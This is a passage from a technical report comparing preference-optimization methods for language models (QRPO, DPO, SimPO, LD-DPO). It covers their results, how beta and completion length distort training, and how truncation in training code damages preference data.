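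Matrenok and colleagues trained Llama on Magpie-Air with different numbers $n$ of reference completions. When the training completions came from the reference model itself, results improved steadily as $n$ increased. When the training completions came from the stronger model that wrote the dataset, one or three reference completions worked nearly as well as many. Most of the stronger model's answers outscore almost everything the reference model writes, so a few comparisons are enough to rank them near the top of that model's completions.

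The better source of training data depended on beta. At a beta of 0.1, training on completions from the reference model gave better results than training on the dataset's completions, even with relatively few reference completions. At 0.003, the dataset's completions gave the best results of all, and the reference model's came close only with many reference completions.

### Results on chat and coding

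Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO, REBEL and SimPO, a preference method that has no reference model and averages log-probabilities over a completion's length. They trained 225 models with each method. Of these, 216 were for chat, covering nine settings of beta and the learning rate for each combination of two starting models, two datasets and six ways of preparing the data. The other nine were for coding. The reward model ArmoRM supplied the rewards for QRPO and REBEL and nearly all of the preference labels for DPO and SimPO.

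The table gives final scores for one checkpoint per combination of method, starting model and dataset, chosen using validation prompts. The chat columns give length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, and the coding column gives the average percentage of test cases passed on LeetCode problems.

| Method | Llama, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Mistral, UltraFeedback | Llama, LeetCode |
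|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.1 | 18.1 | 27.6 | 27.2 | 20.9 |
| DPO | 47.7 | 39.4 | 42.1 | 38.8 | 30.2 |
| SimPO | 49.2 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 38.8 | 22.3 |
| REBEL | 46.3 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 31.5 | 26.1 |
| QRPO | 50.6 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 38.8 | 32.7 |

With Llama, QRPO has the best score on both chat datasets, and it leads DPO by more than ten points on UltraFeedback. With Mistral, it is only 0.4 points ahead of SimPO on Magpie-Air and ties with DPO and SimPO on UltraFeedback. Without the length correction, QRPO scores lower than DPO on both datasets with Mistral (46.6 against 49.8, and 36.7 against 39.0). At least one other method also has a slightly higher ArmoRM score than QRPO on each dataset with Mistral.

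The lead on coding is also uncertain. The final score comes from only about 110 problems, and a different set could easily shift it by a few points. On a similar number of validation problems, DPO passed 31.7% of test cases and QRPO 31.6%. Matrenok and colleagues could not afford to repeat the training runs, so their error bars cover only the randomness of evaluation. A gap of a point or two might disappear if the training data were shuffled differently.

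The results do not show that QRPO does well because it uses more of the information in the reward. REBEL uses the exact size of every reward difference, yet it scored below DPO in four of the five columns. QRPO achieved its best chat score on Magpie-Air, where it had only one reference completion per prompt, so its quantile reward could only be 0 or 1, which is no finer than a preference label. QRPO's advantage may come from comparing each completion with the reference model's own output, or from the shape of the loss, but the experiments do not separate these explanations.

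### Do fixed targets stop probability from drifting?

Matrenok and colleagues argue that relative methods often let probability drift toward outputs unlike anything in the data, whereas fixed targets explicitly move it to completions with higher rewards. But their appendix shows that this depends on beta.

A fixed target does remove the freedom to lower both log-ratios together without changing the loss. Here are the two policies from the discussion of likelihood displacement, with the chosen completion's log-ratio first. The chosen completion has an assumed quantile reward of 1 and the rejected one 0.5:

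| Average loss for the pair | Log-ratios +2 and -4 | Log-ratios -5 and -11 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, beta = 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| QRPO, beta = 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.611 |
| QRPO, beta = 0.0003 | 0.1232 | 0.1222 |

The policy that has lowered both probabilities has almost 70 times the QRPO loss of the other policy when beta is 0.1, but a lower loss when beta is 0.0003. At the smaller beta, the target log-ratio for the rejected completion is about -1,660, so the small gain from moving the actual log-ratio from -4 to -11 outweighs the harm from lowering the chosen completion's probability.

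A beta of 0.0003 is realistic, since Matrenok and colleagues used it for their best Llama model on Magpie-Air, and the best QRPO models in all four chat settings had a beta of 0.003 or less. With beta at 0.0003 and one reference completion per prompt, the initial downward push on a completion that lost its comparison is about 400 times as strong as the upward push on one that won, so training consists almost entirely of making bad completions less probable.

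The measured log-ratios agree with this arithmetic. In the offline preference data, chosen completions had an average quantile reward of about 0.91 and rejected ones about 0.45. With beta at 0.1 and a threshold of 0.77, the chosen completions became more probable after an initial dip, and the rejected ones became less probable. With beta at 0.01 or below, both became less probable. When the training completions came from the reference model, their average probability fell at every beta tested, from 0.0001 to 0.1.

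Part of this fall is intended. If the policy exactly reached its targets at a beta of 0.1, the average log-ratio of the reference model's completions would be -2.70, because most of them rank below 0.77. But the loss does not directly constrain completions outside the data, so when the data contain few completions above the threshold, training does not specify where the freed probability goes. Matrenok and colleagues write that training with a small beta relies on the policy to generalize, "without any explicit control over where that mass moves". They saw such runs improve quickly and later deteriorate sharply.

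In one set of runs, QRPO did not improve Mistral on UltraFeedback when it trained on random completions from the model itself. These runs used betas of 0.003 and below, at which only about the top 2% of completions have a positive target. The starting model had a higher validation reward than any later checkpoint. DPO did improve the model when it trained on ranked pairs from the same source.

So fixed targets can prevent drift when beta is fairly large and the data include completions good enough to gain probability. QRPO's best chat scores, however, come from runs with a smaller beta. The published measurements also cover only chosen and rejected completions, so they don't show what happened to the probability of other text.

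For models that must do many tasks, Matrenok and colleagues recommend a larger beta and several rounds of training, with the latest policy as the new reference model in each round. They prove that $N$ rounds with a given beta have the same optimal policy as one round with beta divided by $N$, provided the reward stays the same. But QRPO's ranks change whenever the reference model does, so the policy moves faster than this result implies. With beta at 0.1, each round can make the best completions ten times as probable, so two rounds can make them 100 times as probable. A single round at 0.05 could make them only 20 times as probable.

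### Apertus

*Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger trial of QRPO. After supervised fine-tuning, the team used QRPO to train versions of Apertus, a family of openly documented language models from Switzerland, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

The Apertus team started with about 453,000 prompts and used a classifier to separate out 73,000 politically or culturally controversial ones. Five other language models wrote completions, and the fine-tuned Apertus model wrote ten reference completions per prompt. For ordinary prompts, the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 scored every completion. For controversial prompts, the language model Qwen3-32B rated each completion from 1 to 9 by how well it followed a charter of principles based on Swiss constitutional values, then ranked the five best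 by comparing them in pairs.

For each ordinary prompt, the team trained on two completions. One had to score higher than all ten reference completions, which gives it a quantile reward of 1. The other had to score below the 20th percentile of the reference scores. The team chose these extremes because they worked slightly better in preliminary experiments. QRPO used the two completions as separate examples and DPO used them as a pair, so both methods could train on the same data.

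The final models used a length-normalized form of QRPO with an average beta of about 0.03. At that value, the threshold for raising a completion's probability is about 0.89, so nearly every ordinary prompt supplied one completion that should gain probability and one that should lose it. This setup met both conditions under which fixed targets prevent drift, and met them much better than the best chat runs did.

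Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that QRPO and DPO performed about equally well at 8 billion parameters and that QRPO did better at 70 billion, but they give no scores, so the size of the advantage is unclear. The conference version of their work, *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2026), also lists QRPO among the advances that the team used to stabilize training at scale. The comparison with DPO is not independent, because all three people who wrote the QRPO paper worked on Apertus. It also provides little evidence about the value of fine-grained ranks, since the team had selected completions whose ranks were already close to the top or the bottom.

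## How the length of a completion distorts the signal

Training for the final Apertus models used a length-normalized form of QRPO. The usual reason for normalizing is that a log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so longer completions tend to have log-ratios further from zero. Suppose the policy's log-probability is 0.01 higher than the reference model's at every token, making each token about 1% more probable. The log-ratio is then 1 for a completion of 100 tokens and 10 for one of 1,000 tokens. The policy is 2.7 times as likely as the reference model to write the short completion and 22,000 times as likely to write the long one.

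### A longer sum and a preference for length

With beta at 0.1, these two completions have implicit rewards of 0.1 and 1. If they form a pair, the DPO loss is 0.34 when the judge preferred the longer one (a margin of 0.9) and 1.24 when the judge preferred the shorter one (a margin of -0.9). A uniform shift unrelated to content can therefore lower or raise the loss, depending only on whether the preferred completion is the longer one.

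The sum magnifies changes, but it does not by itself favor long answers. If the longer completion won half of all comparisons, training would push its probability up in half of the pairs and down in the other half, and the effects would largely cancel.

Labels that favor long answers are a separate cause of longer completions. Human and AI judges often choose the longer of two answers, sometimes because it contains more and sometimes just because it looks more thorough. A policy that learns to write longer answers is then fitting the labels correctly, and RLHF would teach it the same thing.

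Even a very slight preference for longer answers can make them much longer. Suppose the reference model stops after each sentence with a probability of 10%, so that its answers average ten sentences, and that judges care only about length but prefer an answer with ten extra sentences only 51.4% of the time. This corresponds to a reward of 0.0054 per sentence. With beta at 0.1, the exact solution of the RLHF objective raises the probability of continuing after each sentence from 90% to 95%, which doubles the average answer to 20 sentences. The KL divergence is only 0.33, so the penalty does little to prevent this. With beta at 0.5, the average would be about 11 sentences. With beta at 0.05, answers would grow without limit unless the developer capped them.

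### Longer answers after DPO

DPO lengthens answers by far more than the difference between chosen and rejected completions would suggest. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia-2.8B on two of the tasks from the original DPO experiments. Chosen completions averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in the dialogue data, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in the summarization data. After DPO, the models' answers were about twice as long as those in the data. Smaller values of beta led to longer answers, as in the calculation above.

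Most of the growth in length came early. In a dialogue run with beta at 0.1, answers nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of a pass through the data. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at the same point, after which only the length and the KL divergence kept rising. GPT-4 tends to favor long answers, and Park and colleagues suspect that this bias explains part of the early gain in win rate.

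They also found that length had little or no relation to the implicit reward on the chosen and rejected completions in the data, but explained 30% to 46% of its variance on the trained policy's own answers. They conclude that DPO exploits length outside its training distribution, much as a policy in RLHF exploits a reward model.

However, part of this correlation may arise simply because the log-ratio is summed over tokens. When the policy generates the text, the expected log-ratio of each token is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model at that position, which is never negative. Longer answers therefore tend to have a higher total log-ratio even if the policy has no preference for length. The doubled answers are better evidence of such a preference than the correlation is.

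A more recent study comes from the technology company T-Tech, whose developers built a model for more than 200 internal applications. Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026), in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, compared several training methods on Qwen3-8B. These are the results on a Russian version of Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests on which an AI judge compares each answer with a baseline:

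| Training | Score | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 74.9 | 1,388 |
| DPO | 85.1 | 2,064 |
| DPO, data rebalanced toward shorter chosen answers | 85.6 | 2,010 |
| GRPO with a length penalty | 82.7 | 1,274 |
| GRPO with a length penalty and a stronger KL penalty | 86.0 | 1,220 |

DPO made answers 49% longer according to the table from Tsymboi and colleagues, although their text says the length nearly doubled. On the company's own benchmark, answers grew by 25%, from 308 to 384 tokens. DPO on a separate set of instruction-following data made answers about 1.5 times as long without improving how well the model followed instructions.

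The paper attributes the longer answers to the reward model scoring verbose answers higher. GRPO's behavior supports this explanation. When the reward model's score was the only training signal, GRPO lengthened answers even more than DPO had, and the policy began generating extra questions and answering them. DPO's loss cannot have caused this, because GRPO does not fit log-ratios to preference labels. Rebalancing the DPO data barely helped, but the labels may still contribute, because even a very slight remaining preference for length could be enough.

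The last row also shows that a high score did not require longer answers. The length penalty lowered the reward based on how the answer's length compared with the lengths of a much larger model's answers to the same prompt. With this penalty and a stronger KL penalty, GRPO scored slightly higher than DPO while using 41% fewer tokens.

### The length trend in the QRPO experiments

Matrenok and colleagues looked for length bias in their best models. For each prompt, they compared the length of the trained model's answer with the lengths of the reference model's answers, then plotted this relative length against the implicit reward. For the Llama models trained on Magpie-Air, the implicit reward rose with length after DPO and SimPO. SimPO's answers were shorter than DPO's on average, but the trend was just as strong. QRPO and REBEL showed hardly any trend.

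The QRPO paper conjectures that the difference in length bias comes from the reward signal. ArmoRM, the reward model in these experiments, was trained specifically to counteract length bias. QRPO and REBEL use its scores, while DPO and SimPO use only preference labels derived from them, and converting scores to labels may reintroduce the bias.

This explanation fits REBEL better than QRPO, whose best model on Magpie-Air learned from quantile rewards as coarse as preference labels. The shape of the loss could explain the result equally well, since QRPO and REBEL use a squared loss with finite targets, whereas DPO and SimPO use a logistic loss that keeps falling as the margin widens. The comparison also uses each method's best model, and these models may have moved different distances from the reference model, which affects the correlation.

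Answers can be long even when the trend is weak. With Llama on UltraFeedback, QRPO won 65.6% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons before the length correction and 49.8% after it, while the correction raised the win rates of the other three methods. QRPO's answers in this setting were therefore probably much longer than the baseline's.

### Correcting the margin

Park and colleagues proposed an early remedy, which subtracts a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the reward in the RLHF objective. The derivation of DPO then goes through as before, and the margin becomes

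$$m + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in completion $y$. The new term looks like a bonus for longer chosen completions, but it has the opposite effect. When the chosen completion is longer, the term already accounts for part of the preference and leaves less for the policy to learn. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, beta at 0.1 and a chosen completion 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the initial weight of the pair falls from 0.050 to 0.027. If the chosen completion is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.073.

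In the experiments, policies trained with this penalty and a small $\beta$ wrote answers about as long as those of ordinary DPO with a $\beta$ of 0.5. At that length, their win rates were higher by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summarization. But the penalty applies equally to every token, and the developer has to choose $\alpha$ for each dataset.

Length-normalized DPO divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the completion:

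$$m_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\, \rho(y_w) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\, \rho(y_l)$$

The Allen Institute for AI used this loss for Tülu 3, a family of openly documented language models, and Liquid AI used length-normalized preference optimization for its LFM2 models. A shift of 0.01 per token now contributes the same amount to both terms and drops out of the margin, whatever the lengths. (The divisor has to be the length of the whole completion, which is a problem when preprocessing has cut the completion short.)

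Length normalization also gives the tokens of the shorter completion larger coefficients, so the gradients for a shared opening no longer cancel as they do in ordinary DPO. If the chosen completion has five tokens and the rejected one has ten, the upward push on any words they share at the start is twice the downward push, so training makes those words more likely. If the chosen completion is the longer one, training makes them less likely.

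### Why beta has to change

A value of beta that works in ordinary DPO is far too small after length normalization. With beta at 0.1, ordinary DPO predicts a 90% preference when the two log-ratios differ by 22 in total. With normalization, they have to differ by 22 *per token*, which would make tokens billions of times more or less probable. The loss would hardly restrain the policy, and its gradient would be tiny.

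Developers compensate by multiplying beta by a typical completion length. Hernández-Cano and colleagues set beta to 5 for Apertus, and beta divided by completion length averaged about 0.03. That corresponds to a length of about 167 tokens, although the mean length must have been somewhat higher, because short completions count for more in an average of reciprocals.

The effective beta is then 0.1 for a completion of 50 tokens, 0.01 for one of 500 and 0.005 for one of 1,000. The same configured value therefore restrains the total log-ratio much more strongly for short completions than for long ones.

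### SimPO

SimPO, which Meng and colleagues proposed in 2024, also divides by length but drops the reference model. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left( \frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma \right)$$

The constant $\gamma$ is the margin by which the chosen completion's score has to exceed the rejected one's before the loss counts the pair as correctly ranked. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) used a $\beta$ of 2 and a $\gamma$ of 1 for SimPO when comparing it with its own method. With these values, the chosen completion's average log-probability per token has to exceed the rejected one's by 0.5.

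SimPO has no reference model to store or run, so training on a pair takes the computation of six forward passes instead of eight for DPO. But its loss doesn't depend on how probable each completion was before training. In Roitman's example about quantum entanglement, the textbook definition was more probable than the coin answer under both models. If the two answers had the same length, SimPO would count the pair as wrongly ranked, even though the policy had moved in the right direction. SimPO also has no term that keeps the policy close to its starting point, so the learning rate and the length of the run have to limit how far it moves.

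### Down-weighting the extra tokens

LD-DPO, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, keeps the first part of each completion at full weight and reduces the weight of the rest. The cutoff is the length of the shorter completion in the pair, $l_p = \min(|y_w|, |y_l|)$. The modified log-probability is

$$\log \hat{\pi}_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{l_p} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \alpha \sum_{t=l_p+1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

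with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the length penalty above.) At 1 the formula gives ordinary DPO, and at 0 it ignores everything beyond the shared length. Take the completions of 100 and 1,000 tokens again, with a shift of 0.01 per token, and weight the reference model's log-probabilities in the same way. The log-ratio of the shorter completion stays at 1. That of the longer one falls from 10 to 5.5 when $\alpha$ is 0.5, and to 1 when $\alpha$ is 0.

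Unlike length normalization, LD-DPO gives the tokens of a shared opening equal and opposite coefficients, so their gradients still cancel. But it gives the shorter completion's end-of-sequence token full weight and the longer one's a weight of $\alpha$. If the longer completion is chosen and $\alpha$ is small, the policy learns not to stop where the shorter one stopped but learns little about where to stop instead. LD-DPO also needs a second completion to define the shared length, so it cannot be applied to QRPO.

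Length matters in DPO because a long completion contributes more tokens to the summed log-probability. Liu and colleagues instead justify the method with the derivative of the DPO loss with respect to each completion's probability. This derivative is larger for the less probable completion, which is usually the longer one, and they infer that DPO concentrates on raising the probability of long chosen completions. They overlook that training changes parameters, and that a parameter's effect on a completion's probability is proportional to that probability. This smaller effect cancels the larger derivative, so the DPO gradient gives both log-probabilities coefficients of the same size.

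LD-DPO can work even if this argument for it fails. Liu and colleagues trained base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama2-13B, Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B on UltraFeedback, with $\alpha$ ranging from 0.1 to 1. They report that LD-DPO's answers were 10% to 40% shorter than DPO's and consistently scored higher than those of DPO and the other methods tested, including SimPO and the length penalty of Park and colleagues. They also found that DPO is more sensitive to length in weaker models, so a smaller $\alpha$ suits those models.

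### Length-normalized QRPO

QRPO has no second completion to compare with, so dividing the log-ratio by length requires a matching change to the partition function. Hernández-Cano and colleagues replace beta with $\beta/|y|$ everywhere in the loss:

$$L = \left( R_q(x, y) - \frac{\beta}{|y|} \log Z_{|y|} - \frac{\beta}{|y|}\, \rho(y) \right)^2, \qquad Z_{|y|} = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\left( e^{|y|/\beta} - 1 \right)$$

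The partition function in ordinary QRPO is one number for the whole dataset. Here it depends on the length of the completion, and so does the target. With the Apertus value of 5 for beta, the targets are:

| Tokens | Effective beta | Quantile needed for an upward push | Target log-ratio at quantile 1 | Target log-ratio at quantile 0.5 | Per token at quantile 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.77 | +2.3 | -2.7 | -0.054 |
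| 150 | 0.033 | 0.89 | +3.4 | -11.6 | -0.077 |
| 500 | 0.01 | 0.95 | +4.6 | -45.4 | -0.091 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.97 | +5.3 | -94.7 | -0.095 |

For mediocre completions, normalization makes the target per token roughly independent of length, since it approaches -0.1 as length grows. But the probability of the best completions can rise by a factor of only about $|y|/\beta$, so their target per token shrinks from 0.046 at 50 tokens to 0.005 at 1,000. A long completion also needs a higher rank than a short one does before training raises its probability.

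Hernández-Cano and colleagues ran ablations of QRPO and DPO with and without length normalization. They report, again without scores, that normalization consistently improved downstream performance for both methods, so they used it in the final models.

### Do the normalized targets define a policy?

Hernández-Cano and colleagues say they divide beta by length in every part of the loss to keep the partition function correct. Whether the targets then form a valid probability distribution depends on how rank and length are related. The derivation below is original to this report.

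If every completion reached its target, its probability would be $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R_q |y|/\beta} / Z_{|y|}$. Write $P(T)$ for the probability that the reference model's completion has $T$ tokens. Grouping the completions of a prompt by length, the target probabilities add up to

$$\sum_T P(T)\, \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{R_q T/\beta} \,\big|\, |y| = T\big]}{Z_T}$$

where the expectation is over the reference model's completions of length $T$. Suppose their quantile rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 at every length, which means that length gives no information about rank. The expectation is then

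$$\int_0^1 e^{\,tT/\beta}\, dt = \frac{\beta}{T}\left(e^{T/\beta} - 1\right) = Z_T$$

Every fraction equals 1, so the total is $\sum_T P(T) = 1$. The targets therefore define a proper policy, which generates completions of each length exactly as often as the reference model does.

However, QRPO guarantees an even spread of ranks only across all completions of a prompt, not within each length. Suppose half of the reference model's completions have 50 tokens and half have 500, with beta at 5. If the best 5% are all long, and rank is otherwise unrelated to length, the target probabilities add up to 132%. No policy can match them all, so training can only reach a compromise, as it does when ties make the ordinary QRPO targets impossible. If the best 5% are all short instead, the targets add up to only 68%, and the policy has to give some completions more probability than their targets.

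Ranking each completion only against reference completions of similar length would restore the even spread. But it would require far more than the ten reference completions per prompt that Apertus used, and it would remove any credit that longer answers deserve for being better.

### Leaving the original objective

Length-normalized DPO does not have this problem with totals, because the unknown constant for each prompt still cancels. It does have a different optimal policy from ordinary DPO. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and the policy fits the preferences perfectly, then

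$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,|y|\,(r(x, y) - c(x))/\beta}$$

where $c(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the solution of the RLHF objective, two answers with the same reward gain or lose probability by the same factor. Here the factor depends on length. With beta at 5 and rewards 0.1 above $c(x)$, an answer of 100 tokens becomes 7.4 times as probable and one of 200 tokens 55 times. Below $c(x)$, the longer answer loses more. Normalization therefore removes length from the margin but brings it back into the optimal policy, and it can even favor long answers among the good ones.

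The main objection to normalizing by length is that training on a normalized loss no longer aims for the exact solution of the KL-regularized objective, which gives DPO and QRPO their theoretical appeal. Matrenok and colleagues make the same criticism of many DPO variants, including SimPO, which they describe as relying on a built-in assumption about length instead of the original implicit reward.

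The argument for normalization is that it works better in practice. Training runs stop long before they reach an optimal policy, and normalization keeps the longest completions from dominating the updates before then. The Apertus ablations support this most directly, because they compare each method with its own normalized form. SimPO came close to QRPO on several chat comparisons but barely improved on the starting model at coding. Because SimPO also removes the reference model, its poor coding result may have little to do with length normalization.

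## What goes wrong when completions are cut short

Dividing a completion's log-probability by its number of tokens makes sense only if the completion is whole, but training programs often cut completions to fit a length limit. If a judge compares two whole answers and the program then shortens the longer one, DPO trains on the log-probability of the remaining text using a label that describes the original. QRPO has the same mismatch when the score is for the whole completion but the log-probability covers only part of it.

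### Why trainers have a length limit

Memory use grows with the length of the sequences in a batch, and the program usually pads every sequence to the length of the longest. A single answer of 8,000 tokens can therefore run a GPU out of memory even if it handles ordinary answers easily, and a length limit prevents this.

Hugging Face's DPO trainer has a default limit of 1,024 tokens for the prompt and completion together. A prompt of 300 tokens leaves 724 for the completion, or about 540 English words. In T-Tech's experiments, the fine-tuned model's answers on the Russian Arena-Hard averaged 1,388 tokens even before DPO, so the default would cut an answer of average length. Models that write out their reasoning need even more room. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes models whose training includes a DPO stage and which have an optional thinking mode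 and a context window of 262,144 tokens, 256 times the trainer's default limit.

Truncating text-only examples usually raises no error, and training continues on the damaged examples. For models that also process images, Hugging Face warns that truncation can remove image tokens and make training fail, and it recommends turning off the length limit.

The trainer's default setting, "keep_start", removes tokens from the end of the sequence, while an alternative, "keep_end", removes them from the beginning. Both damage the data, but differently. Hugging Face has deprecated "keep_end", without giving a reason in the documentation, and will remove it in version 2.0.0 of TRL, the library that contains the trainer.

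### Losing the end

"keep_start" truncation removes the last tokens of a long completion, including the end-of-sequence token. The summed log-probability of the remaining prefix is the log of the probability that an answer *begins* this way. In the Canberra example, the prefix has a probability of 10.8%, while the complete answer has a probability of 6.5%.

A missing end-of-sequence token also distorts what the policy learns about stopping. Suppose the chosen completion has 1,500 tokens, the rejected one has 600, and the limit leaves room for 900. As in LD-DPO, the policy learns not to stop where the rejected answer stopped, but it doesn't learn where to stop instead. If the longer answer is the rejected one, training encourages the early stop but doesn't discourage the late one. Judges tend to prefer longer answers, so the longer answer should be the chosen one more often, and the net effect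 should be longer answers. Adding an end-of-sequence token after the cut would be worse, because the policy would then learn from chosen completions to stop in mid-sentence.

Long prompts leave little room for the completions. If the prompt takes up 1,000 tokens of the 1,024-token limit, each completion keeps 24. If the prompt fills the whole limit, both completions are empty and have a log-probability of 0 under both models. The margin is then 0, the loss is 0.693, and there is no gradient.

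DPO also learns nothing from a pair of completions that first differ after the cut. For example, two solutions to a mathematics problem may agree until the last line, or two programs may differ only in a final condition. Their prefixes are identical, so the upward and downward pushes cancel exactly and the loss stays at log 2, or about 0.693. Pairs that still have this loss late in training are a warning sign of the problem.

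With length normalization, the training code also has to divide a truncated completion's log-ratio by either its original length or its truncated length. Suppose a chosen completion of 2,000 tokens is cut to 900, and the rejected completion has 500 tokens and is not cut. If the policy's log-probability is 0.01 higher than the reference model's at every token, normalization should remove this shift from the margin. Dividing the chosen completion's remaining log-ratio of 9 by its original length gives 0.0045, but the rejected completion's average is 0.01, so the shift doesn't cancel. Hugging Face's normalized loss divides by the number of tokens in the mask, which is 900 here. The shift then cancels, but the loss uses the average over the first 900 tokens in place of the average over the whole answer.

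The two averages can differ a lot. *Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) measured the KL divergence between a DPO-trained Llama 3 model and its supervised fine-tuned starting point, token by token. The divergence was high at the first tokens and much lower later, so the opening of an answer doesn't represent the rest.

In length-normalized QRPO, the target also depends on the completion's length. With beta at 5, a 2,000-token completion at the median rank has a target log-ratio of about -194, or -0.097 per token. If the program computes the target from the original length but sums log-ratios over only 900 tokens, the target becomes -0.216 per token, more than twice the intended change.

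### Losing the beginning

The "keep_end" setting preserves the ending by cutting tokens from the start of the sequence, so the prompt is cut first. Suppose the prompt has 400 tokens, the chosen completion 500 and the rejected one 900. Prompt and chosen completion together have 900 tokens, which fits the limit of 1,024. Prompt and rejected completion have 1,300, so the first 276 tokens of the prompt are lost, and these may contain the question. The two completions then follow different prompts, so the constant $\beta \log Z(x)$ no longer cancels between them. A completion longer than the limit loses its entire prompt and its own opening words.

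The user jdebaer described another problem in version 0.16.0 of the library in *keep_end can cause NaNs in output logs*. The trainer padded the sequences to equal length, then kept only the last 1,024 positions of each. If the longest sequence in a batch has 3,000 tokens, a sequence of 400 tokens has 2,600 positions of padding after it, so its last 1,024 positions are all padding. The program then computed an average over no tokens and wrote NaN ("not a number") in the logs.

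The NaN in the logs was a symptom of a problem in the loss function, which received a log-probability of 0 for the short completion, equivalent to a probability of 100%. If the reference model's value is also 0, the log-ratio is 0 regardless of the policy, and the pair trains the policy only on the other completion. When the lost completion is the chosen one, DPO can only lower the probability of the rejected one. jdebaer guessed that the developers might consider the problem harmless, but planned to filter out the affected examples. In its current documentation, Hugging Face tells developers who write their own batching code to truncate before padding, which avoids this particular failure.

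### What the log-ratio of a prefix measures

A cut can also reverse the apparent ranking of a pair. In the worked DPO pair, the chosen completion had a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected one -4. Suppose that a cut divides each log-ratio as follows:

| | Chosen | Rejected | Margin, beta = 0.1 | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | +0.5 | +1 | -0.05 | 0.72 | 0.051 |
| After the cut | +1.5 | -5 | | | |
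| Whole completion | +2 | -4 | +0.60 | 0.44 | 0.035 |

The policy ranks the whole completions correctly, but the margin computed on the prefixes is negative. Training on the prefixes therefore gives the pair a weight about 45% higher than it should have. It also applies the entire correction to the opening words, although the rejected answer may have started well and gone wrong only later.

To find out how large such errors can be, we need to know what the log-ratio of a prefix should be. Let $h$ be the first part of a completion. The probability that the optimal policy starts with $h$ is the sum of its probabilities for all completions that start with $h$. Inserting the formula for $\pi^*$ gives

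$$\pi^*(h \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(h \mid x)}{Z(x)}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, h)}\big[e^{\,r(x, y)/\beta}\big]$$

The expectation is over the ways in which the reference model might finish the answer. Taking logarithms, we get

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(h \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(h \mid x)} = V(h) - \beta \log Z(x), \qquad V(h) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, h)}\big[e^{\,r(x, y)/\beta}\big]$$

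$V(h)$, the value of the prefix $h$, is the average reward the optimal policy would get by continuing from $h$, minus the KL penalty for the rest of the answer.

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives the same relation one token at a time. It shows that, for the optimal policy, $\beta$ times a token's log-ratio equals the token's reward plus the change in value it causes. If the whole reward arrives at the end of the answer, the earlier tokens have no reward, so adding up $\beta$ times the log-ratios over a prefix gives the value after the prefix minus $\beta \log Z(x)$, the value before the first token.

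For a whole completion, beta times the log-ratio is $r(x, y) - \beta \log Z(x)$. Subtracting the two results gives the error from leaving out the tail:

$$r(x, y) - V(h)$$

This is how much more the actual ending was worth than one could expect from the prefix. It is zero if the answer continued as expected, however long the missing part was.

When beta is small, cutting a completion short often overvalues a bad answer by much more than it undervalues a good one. Suppose that after some prefix, the reference model writes a good ending with reward 1 half the time and a bad ending with reward 0 otherwise. With beta at 0.1, the value of the prefix is 0.93, because the optimal policy would nearly always choose the good ending. Cutting the answer after this prefix therefore undervalues it by 0.07 if it ended well and overvalues it by 0.93 if it ended badly.

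Rafailov and Hejna prove that DPO can represent the preferences produced by any token-level reward, provided that every preference compares texts that start from the same prompt and run to the end. Truncating with `keep_start` breaks this requirement because it cuts off the end of the text. Truncating with `keep_end` breaks it because it cuts from the beginning, so the compared texts no longer start from the same prompt.

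"From r to Q*: Your Language Model is Secretly a Q-Function" also gives some evidence that the log-ratios of a real DPO model behave like changes in value. One example compares a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job offer with a copy containing two errors, a salary of 250k instead of 38k and a management position instead of an entry-level one. The trained model's log-ratios changed at the wrong words and hardly anywhere else. If this is typical, a cut before an error removes most of the information about it. Another test generated text with beam search, which keeps several partial answers and extends the most probable ones. For an optimal policy, this amounts to choosing prefixes by their value. Keeping five partial answers raised win rates by 10% to 15%, but keeping more made the answers much longer and eventually worse. Both tests used a single small model, Pythia-2.8B, and the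 first was only qualitative.

### What DPO learns from prefixes

When DPO trains on truncated completions, each label still depends on how the writer finished the completion. The value DPO learns for an opening therefore depends on the endings that happen to follow it in the data, so its errors are not just noise around the correct prefix values. The following example is this report's own.

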